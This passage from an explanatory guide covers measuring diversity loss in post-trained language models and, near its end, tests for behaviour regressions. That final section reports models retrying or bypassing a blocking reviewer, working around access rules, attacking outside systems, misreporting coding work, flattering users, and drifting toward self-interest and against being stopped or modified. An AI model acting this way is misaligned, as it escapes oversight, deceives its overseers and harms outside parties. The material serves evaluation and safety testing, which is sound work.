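To compare meanings, developers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The usual measure, often called SBERT after a family of embedding models, is the average distance over all pairs of answers:

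$$D_{\text{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how far this measure can diverge from word counts. The paper compares versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using 16 sampled answers to each prompt. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a version trained to reason before answering, while the SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning version used more varied language, but its stories were much more alike. A developer who tracked only word counts would have recorded a large gain in diversity.

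EAD pools all the text, so a base model that repeats itself within a single story also gets a low score. Part of the rise in EAD may therefore come from less repetition within stories rather than greater differences between them.

Embedding distance has weaknesses too. An average distance of 0.125 between 16 answers could mean that they all differ slightly, or that 15 are identical and one is completely unrelated. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to give more varied answers, avoids this problem by rewarding each answer for its distance from its nearest neighbour. For very short answers, developers can count the different ones. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model asked 100 times to name a shade of blue gave about 18 different shades before the diversity training and 40 after it.

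### Scoring contradictions

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues turn this into a similarity score, averaged over both orders of the two answers:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_{\text{implies}}(i,j) - P_{\text{contradicts}}(i,j) + P_{\text{implies}}(j,i) - P_{\text{contradicts}}(j,i)\big]$$

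NLI diversity is 1 minus the average of $s_{ij}$ over all pairs. It is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. On the story prompts, it fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, even as the embeddings moved closer together.

The classifier cannot distinguish a range of viewpoints from inconsistency. When Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning model answer school mathematics questions without its usual reasoning, its accuracy fell from 93% to 75% and its NLI diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while its SBERT distance stayed at about 0.05. They attribute the extra diversity to a greater variety of wrong answers. They also compare sentences by position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look logically unrelated.

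### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

The entropy at the first token of a solution is 0.69 nats if the model is equally likely to begin with "Factor" or "Draw", and 0.06 nats if it begins with "Factor" 99% of the time. Developers can compute this entropy during training without an embedding model or a judge, and a sudden fall is a useful early warning. But a choice between "Sure" and "Yes" adds as much entropy as a choice between two methods.

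*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of generated stories by computing entropy over labels instead of tokens. A language model gives each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. If half the stories take place in a village, a quarter in a forest and a quarter in a city, the entropy for location is 1.04 nats. If all take place in a forest, it is zero, however different their wording. The measure is easy to interpret but misses any difference that the labels do not cover.

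### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use to count the effective number of species in a habitat. A developer first fills a table with the similarity of every pair of answers, usually the cosine of their embeddings, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The score is calculated from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table, which add up to 1:

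$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If the answers fall into groups that are identical inside and completely dissimilar to one another, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the answers. Sixteen answers in two groups of eight give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, and a score of

$$\exp\big(-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5)\big) = 2.0$$

With groups of twelve and four, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25:

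$$\exp\big(-(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25)\big) \approx 1.75$$

There are still two kinds of answer, but the effective number is lower because one kind is much more common. Sixteen identical answers have a single eigenvalue of 1 and score 1.

| 16 answers | Average distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Groups of 15 and 1 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Groups of 12 and 4 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
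| Two groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 0.93 | 8 |

The average distance between outputs hardly changes when the number of groups rises from four to eight, but the Vendi Score doubles. The Vendi Score is therefore better at detecting a loss of variety in a model whose outputs are still varied. On the story prompts, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

If developers calculate the Vendi Score from the same embeddings as the SBERT distance, errors in the embeddings affect both measures, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The Vendi Score also counts nonsense as diversity, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it with a measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that differ in their sensitivity to rare answers. For 16 answers in groups of 15 and 1, a version that emphasises rare answers (order 0.1) gives 1.86,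 while the version most sensitive to duplicates (infinite order) gives 1.07.

### How many problems remain within reach

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can measure whether variety is useful. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, the model generates $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and $c$ of them turn out to be correct:

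$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 20 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is $1 - 8568/15504 = 0.45$. Using the 10% success rate directly gives $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator requires independent answers, and enough of them relative to $k$ for a stable result.

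Pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose the reference model has a 20% chance of solving each of 90 problems in a test of 100, and no chance on the other 10. The candidate has an 80% chance on 70 of those 90 problems and no chance on the other 30 in the test. Pass@1 rises from 18% to 56%, but pass@16 falls from about 87% to 70%. The candidate solves 70 problems more reliably but can no longer solve 20 that the reference model sometimes solved.

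Karouzos and colleagues report a milder case. Between SFT and the final version of Olmo's instruction-following model, accuracy on algebra problems rose from 56.2% to 70.8%, while pass@16 fell from 83.2% to 81.2%. The drop in pass@16 amounts to ten of the 500 problems and could be due to chance.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found larger gaps when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. A model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning if it tries often enough, so the researchers read the solutions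 to school mathematics problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the models' success on those problems.

Later results show that the reversal does not always happen. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting point on programming problems at every $k$ up to 1,024. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the curves crossed on competition mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 in some settings and lowered it in others, and lowered it slightly on average. A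 developer therefore has to measure pass@k for each candidate rather than infer it from the training method.

### Counting solution methods

Pass@k can also rise while a model uses fewer methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct mathematical solutions used the same approach. Neither word-pair distance nor embedding distance matched the participants' judgements well. Most solutions to a problem share the same setup and notation, which hides differences in method. Light rewording was also enough to make solutions with the same method measure further apart than solutions with different methods.

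Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by method. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and its pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%. On a separate set of problems with several known methods, the average number of methods in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

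A measure like this loses its value if developers also train on it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety as judged by a smaller Qwen model. During training, the number of methods counted by that judge fell by 18%, but the number counted by GPT-5.2 fell by 38%. The model had learned to produce solutions that only the training judge counted as different.

### Agreement with human judgement

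Tevet and Berant tested the measures on sets of five replies whose variety they had controlled. Crowd workers wrote five replies with different content, then rephrased one of them five times. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the kind of set. Because there are only two kinds, perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.87.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
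|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Human raters did best, followed by embeddings and then word counts. When Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature instead, distinct-n tracked it more closely than human ratings did, which suggests that temperature mostly changes wording.

Newer embedding models have not removed the gap. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories from three models. A score trained to measure diversity matched their ranking of the models better than embedding distance did. The paper also suggests that people see less variety in badly written stories. Tevet and Berant had noticed the same bias and asked raters to score the quality of one reply first, then ignore quality when judging diversity.

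Language models cost less than human judges, but the evidence that they judge variety well is mixed. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes its judge's scores on 18 prompts as highly correlated with human scores, but the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.41. The judge and the humans favoured the same model on nearly every prompt, so the judge was useful for choosing the more varied model but not for measuring the difference on a particular prompt.

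### What must stay fixed

Sampling settings alone can produce an apparent regression. Karouzos and colleagues ran the same base model at its recommended settings and at the settings they used for their comparisons, which lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and changed the cutoff that excludes improbable tokens. EAD fell by 18% on average, the SBERT distance by 11%, the Vendi Score by 10% and NLI diversity by 3%. The best temperature for pass@k also depends on $k$. For one small model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

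The number of distinct answers also depends on how many samples are drawn. If a model chooses evenly among ten different answers, five samples will contain about 4.1 distinct answers on average, and sixteen samples about 8.1. The same model would therefore seem almost twice as varied with sixteen samples as with five.

Developers also have to use the same embedding model throughout. For the Olmo base model's correct solutions to one set of programming tasks, a general embedding model gave a distance of 0.20 and one built for code gave 0.31. Many embedding models ignore text beyond a certain length, so scores for long stories may reflect mainly their openings. The models being compared therefore need the same length limit, and developers should report the average length of their answers alongside the scores.

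The prompts must also stay the same, because some lead to much more varied outputs than others. The Olmo base model's SBERT distance was 0.54 on story prompts but 0.15 on algebra. Karouzos and colleagues calculate each measure within a prompt before averaging over prompts, and they remove any reasoning that precedes the final answer. The methods described earlier for telling a real drop from noise apply here, with prompts as the units.

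### A small set for routine use

A developer could run these measures on every candidate and its reference model, with 16 answers per prompt:

| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| SBERT distance within prompts | Cheaply detects answers that have become alike in meaning |
| SBERT distance across prompts, one answer each | Detects stock plots and arguments that recur whatever the prompt |
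| EAD | Detects repeated phrases, and helps to expose rewording when it rises as SBERT distance falls |
| Pass@1 and pass@16 on checkable tasks | Shows whether greater reliability has put some problems out of reach |
| Number of methods or story labels, on a sample of prompts | Checks the differences that word counts and embeddings miss |

The Vendi Score can replace the SBERT distance within prompts if the developer prefers to express diversity as an effective number of answers. NLI diversity is worth adding for questions on which people reasonably disagree, as long as someone reads a sample of the contradictions it detects.

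## Where variety is lost in post-training, and when the loss is damage

A lower diversity score does not always mean that training has harmed the model. A model's answers become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones, but also when it starts writing the same story for everyone. To tell the two cases apart, developers have to find out which stage of training removed the variety and what kind of answers disappeared.

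### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues traced where Olmo 3 lost variety during post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turned its base model into finished ones. Olmo's makers published the model after each stage, along with the training data. The study covers 13 versions: the base model, three successive stages of a reasoning model called Think, three of a chat model called Instruct, and six RL-Zero models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and programs to stories and contested topics.

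The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, measured by the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and hardly any afterwards. Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Both ended with nearly the same diversity, and the effective number of different answers among 16 (the Vendi Score) fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

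The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but they improved much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Earlier researchers mostly attributed the loss of variety to particular training methods. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced variety within and across prompts. Later researchers attributed the loss in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues give more weight to the training data, because Think and Instruct went through the same three methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million solutions from only two reasoning models, and a model that imitates two similar models learns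 a narrow range of answers, so there was little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct's data came from more sources, so more variety remained until DPO.

They also tested whether Think's answers were so alike because it wrote out its reasoning. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that this restored no diversity, so the loss must be in the weights. Their published scores support this on most tasks but not on summaries, where the finished model's embedding distance roughly doubled (from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts). The Reddit summaries also became much worse, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%, so much of the added variety may come from poor summaries.

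The comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct was trained from Think after SFT, not from the base model. Its diversity therefore went from 100% to 38%, back up to 62%, and then down to 39% and 34%. The stage that ended at 62% was a 38% loss against the base model but a gain of 24 points over the model it started from. The broader data may have caused that recovery, but any further training of such a narrow model might have done the same. The two data sets also differ in that Instruct's includes calls to software tools and leaves out the reasoning. A clean test would train two copies of the base model on data that differ only in the number of teachers.

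A second study also found that SFT can cause most of the loss. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured variety by how well a separate language model could predict one answer after reading the others, with a correction for incoherent text. In a test on the older Olmo 2, with predictions registered in advance, the variety score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning, so SFT caused about three quarters of the drop. Stock openings may account for part of the drop, because the answers were at most 100 tokens long.

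### Larger models can lose more

Springer and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in two families, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and computed the entropy of labels such as location and genre. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but variety fell with size among the instruction-tuned models. NoveltyBench had first reported this decline in 2025. Asking for several different stories in one prompt raised the variety but did not close the gap to the base models.

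They attribute this to larger models fitting the fine-tuning data more closely, since those data contain a narrower range of stories than the pretraining text. In their training runs, models with a lower loss on fine-tuning data produced less varied output, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. A developer who tests a data set on a small model may therefore underestimate how much variety a large one will lose. Developers also can't detect this problem from a falling loss, which is normally a sign that training is going well.

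### Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

Suppose a reference model answers a problem correctly in 8 of 16 attempts, always by the same method, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. The candidate uses that method correctly all 16 times. Its diversity has collapsed only because the wrong answers disappeared.

Karouzos and colleagues separate this kind of loss from real narrowing by calculating the embedding distance twice, once over all answers ($D_a$) and once over only the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the drop that reflects narrowing among correct answers is

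$$\text{narrowing share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{new}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{new}}}$$

The published scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model give these results:

| Task | $D_a$, base → Instruct | $D_c$, base → Instruct | Narrowing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
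| MBPP, short programs | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, nearly all the lost variety was variety among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, nearly all of it was variety among errors.

Karouzos and colleagues report a narrowing share of 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like a mistake, because the scores give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The remainder for Instruct is 38%, so the two parts may have been swapped. Programming tasks therefore differ, and a developer should not assume that lost variety in code is mostly lost errors.

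The HumanEval result is also shaky. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them, so problems that the base model solved once or never do not count towards its $D_c$. The base model's figure therefore comes from the problems it found easier, while Instruct's covers nearly all the problems. Calculating $D_c$ only on problems where both models have at least two correct answers would make the comparison fairer.

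Losing variety among correct answers is damage only if someone uses that variety. A pupil who wants one solution to an algebra problem loses nothing if the model always solves it the same way, but a system that samples 16 solutions and takes the most common answer may lose a lot of accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems at the first attempt. The one with about twice the diversity among its correct solutions gained 15 points from majority voting, and the other gained 7.

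No program can mark a story as correct, but a developer can apply the same idea with a minimum quality score. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses one in training, to stop a model from earning a diversity reward with irrelevant or malformed answers. A reward model scores five answers from the frozen starting model to each prompt, and the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $\alpha$ sets how strict the threshold is. With scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $\alpha = 0.5$, it comes to 3. Developers could use the same threshold for monitoring by measuring diversity only among answers that reach it.

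A judge model preferred the finished Olmo models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, although the effective number of different stories had fallen by more than 60%. The finished models are better for a reader who wants one story, but probably not for a writer who asks for ten ideas.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

For problems with checkable answers, the loss of variety is most serious when the model can no longer solve a problem at all. Yue and colleagues concluded from their crossing pass@k curves that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but teaches it no fundamentally new ones. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models. As training went on, accuracy at the first attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning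 algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current reinforcement learning mostly preserves what the base model could already solve.

Several replies describe tasks on which the base model failed completely. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model never solved mazes with two turns, even in 512 attempts, but solved about 10% of them after reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved none of a family of programming puzzles within 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found gains on logic puzzles, which the base models had probably seen less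 often in pretraining than mathematics and code.

These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model anything new, but they do not show that it usually does so on familiar material, where Yue and colleagues found losses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, still called the debate unresolved.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests how both sides can be right. Once a model has solved a problem at least once, more training on it reduces variety and adds almost nothing to the chance of solving it within many attempts. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model could not, even though such training tends to lower pass@256 overall. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had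 failed in all eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

Evidence also suggests that a model can keep much of the accuracy gain without losing so much variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but 16 of its answers had on average only 3.2 different openings among them, against 15.6 for the base model. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions and used the trained model's token only where the two models' most probable tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This combination reached 18.4% accuracy and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Because both models have to run at every step, the method is more useful for diagnosis than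 as a practical remedy, but it shows that the model did not have to lose all of that variety to become more accurate.

A developer can detect regressions without settling this dispute by listing the problems that the reference model solved within $k$ attempts and the candidate did not. As with negative flips, some of these losses will be due to chance. If both models have a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, then in nearly half of all comparisons, one model will solve it within 256 attempts and the other will not. The developer should therefore sample the lost problems again before treating them as regressions.

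A problem that the candidate can no longer solve matters more if another round follows, because the model will have no correct solutions of its own to learn from in that round.

### Training on a model's own outputs

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) study a series of models, each trained on text generated by the one before. They distinguish early collapse, in which rare outputs disappear, from late collapse, in which outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary very little.

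Sampling alone is enough to cause this. Imagine that each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. A kind of answer with probability $q$ is missing from $M$ samples with probability

$$(1-q)^M$$

An answer that appears once in a thousand times has a 37% chance of being missing from a training set of 1,000 samples. Once it is missing, no later model can produce it. If sampling and retraining continue long enough, only one kind of answer survives, and each kind's chance of surviving equals its original share.

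An average diversity score gives little warning of the early stage. In this example, about 84% of such one-in-a-thousand answers are gone after ten rounds, but the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds has fallen by only about 1%. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, also argues for watching the tail of the distribution, because recursive training cuts it off instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly.

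Real pipelines can lose variety much faster, because they rarely sample without bias. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that a low sampling temperature, a strict cutoff for improbable tokens and a small number of candidate answers all remove rare cases. Suppose a model begins a solution with algebra 90% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. If the next model learns these odds and generates its own training data at the same temperature, the odds after two rounds are 6,561 to 1.

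Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles. Each later generation started from the same pretrained model and trained on its predecessor's continuations of those articles. Performance on real text got worse over the generations. The models increasingly produced text that the first model found highly probable, but they also produced some text that it would never have generated. These accumulated errors can keep a diversity score high while genuine variety shrinks, which is another reason to measure diversity only among good answers. The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of collapse, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

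When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the model's performance declined only slightly. Later research has focused on how much real data is enough and how to add it. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Meta similarly added samples from all earlier rounds to address Llama 2's decline in rhyming. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one paper that argues accumulation only delays collapse, and another in which the share of real data must stay above a certain level.

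Keeping every human-written example doesn't keep the human share of the training data fixed. If a developer starts with 100,000 human-written examples and adds 100,000 synthetic ones per round, the human share falls to 50% after one round and 9% after ten. Keeping the share fixed means giving the human examples more weight or collecting new ones. Until researchers settle the question, a fixed share is the more cautious choice.

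### Limits that depend on the task

The same loss of diversity can be harmless on one kind of prompt and serious on another, so a single limit on the average over all tasks makes little sense. The limits below are illustrative and apply to the drop in diversity relative to a fixed reference model.

| Kind of prompt | What to measure | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with one short answer | Accuracy | No limit on diversity |
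| Problems with several solution methods | Diversity among correct answers, problems lost within 16 attempts | 30% |
| Summaries and practical advice | Diversity among answers above a quality threshold | 30% |
| Stories and brainstorming | The same, plus the entropy of story labels | 10% |
| Contested questions of value | The same, plus a list of viewpoints | 10%, with no viewpoint missing |

The second limit should be stricter if the model's own solutions will become training data for the next round.

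Evaluators need a list of viewpoints for questions of value because they cannot tell from embedding distance which opinions have disappeared. On one set of contested topics, the embedding distance between the Think model's answers fell by 78%, yet the answers still contradicted one another, which may or may not reflect a range of opinions. Someone has to sort the answers by position, or have a model do it, and check that each reasonable position still appears.

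The base model is a poor reference for the strict limits. The two finished Olmo models kept only 37% of its diversity on stories, so a 10% limit on diversity loss would have rejected both, even though the judge strongly preferred their writing. A better reference is the first fine-tuned model whose quality and variety the developer found acceptable. The drop in diversity from the base model is still worth recording because it shows how much variety might be recoverable.

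Measuring variety after every stage helps a developer identify which stage to repair. On school mathematics, the embedding distance of Olmo's Instruct model was 0.105 after SFT, rose to 0.141 after DPO and fell to 0.078 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning removed nearly half of the variety left after DPO, so the obvious first repair to try would be repeating that stage alone with different data or settings. A developer who tested only the finished model might have blamed DPO, which did worse on average across the 15 tasks.

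Sixteen answers per prompt are enough for these averages but too few to detect rare answers reliably. A kind of answer that the reference model gives 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and it takes about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers could therefore choose a few dozen creative and contested prompts, sample the reference model several hundred times on each, list the rare but good answers, and check every candidate model against that list.

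## Finding changes in behaviour that no benchmark covers

A model can keep all its abilities and still start to flatter its users, or claim that it ran a test when it did not. Developers can test for these behaviours once they know to look for them. But a round of fine-tuning can also create habits that nobody has anticipated. To find those, developers need methods that don't require them to know the behaviour in advance, such as counting words or replaying real tasks.

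### Tests for named behaviours

A behaviour test puts the candidate and the reference model in the same situation, chosen to elicit bad behaviour, and counts how often each misbehaves. To test for flattery, a developer can ask a question with a known answer, object when the model answers correctly, and count how often it abandons that answer. Kaplan (2026) tried a test of this kind in a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. OpenAI had no such test when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

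Tests of refusals need both dangerous requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the dangerous requests, so only the harmless ones show that it refuses too much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests of whether a model acts without permission. Both models used maximum reasoning effort in the first three tests.

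| Situation | Failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has just blocked a command | Retrying or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or content rule stands in the way | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A security exercise is nearly impossible, but a system outside it holds a planted answer | Attacking that system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work, no rules on when to ask the user | Any unauthorised or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
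| Office work, with such rules | Any unauthorised or harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

In two further tests of false reporting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed ten times as often to mention that its search tool was unavailable.

OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. The comparison between the models is more informative, but it depends on whether they were given the rules. In the office tasks, Sol failed 5.5 times as often as Astra without the rules and 2.7 times as often with them. A developer should therefore test each model both with and without the instructions it will have in the product.

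A zero on one test is also weak evidence about other situations. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in a different set of simulated security exercises. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly.

### A behaviour test with a known error

Kaplan designed a behaviour test that also measures its own random error and tried it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

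The test starts from 30 questions about one disposition, such as whether the model declines options that would expand its own resources or access beyond what its task needs. Another model rewrites each question six ways, giving 180 prompts. Both versions of the model answer every prompt, and a separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between the two versions' shares of aligned answers, with the answers paired by prompt. A second set of 30 questions covers whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third set consists of 35 harmful requests.

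Kaplan next runs a null comparison, in which each model answers every prompt twice and the two sets of answers are compared as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any apparent drift is a false alarm. With 95% confidence intervals, about 2 in 40 comparisons should produce a false alarm. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, there were 2 for self-interest, 1 for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests, or 2.5% overall. This test covers only the randomness of the answers and their scoring. An unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a developer should run both versions on the same server.

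The confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions. Software draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all six wordings of each. It calculates the drift for that sample, repeats the whole process 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Treating the six wordings as independent questions would have made some standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.7.

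To check that the test detects drift when there is some, Kaplan created it in known doses. Each version of the models trained on the same 6,000 medical questions, but with a different share of subtly harmful answers. The table gives the drift in self-interest relative to a version trained only on correct answers:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
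| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unharmed with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, hid about four fifths of the drift, possibly because the training answers contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly. A developer who tests only the default setting can accept a candidate that misbehaves when a customer switches reasoning off to save money.

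When the test detects no drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound to show how much drift could still be present. The bound is the smallest range symmetric around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, so an interval from −3 to +1 points gives a bound of ±3. For the 75% model with reasoning on, it was about ±3 points. Kaplan calculated these bounds after the experiments, whereas an earlier version of the instrument, built to measure output quality, used bounds fixed in advance. Calculating them afterwards is fine for describing a result, but a gate needs a bound fixed in advance, because a developer who has seen the data can always pick one that the candidate meets.

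With 80% power, the test could detect a drift as small as about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier models. On the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points, so that part of the test could miss a serious loss. Adding questions would help more than improving the labelling model, which contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

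As with benchmarks, an average would have hidden the damage. In the preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by an insignificant 2.6 points, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed, because both words were still rare.

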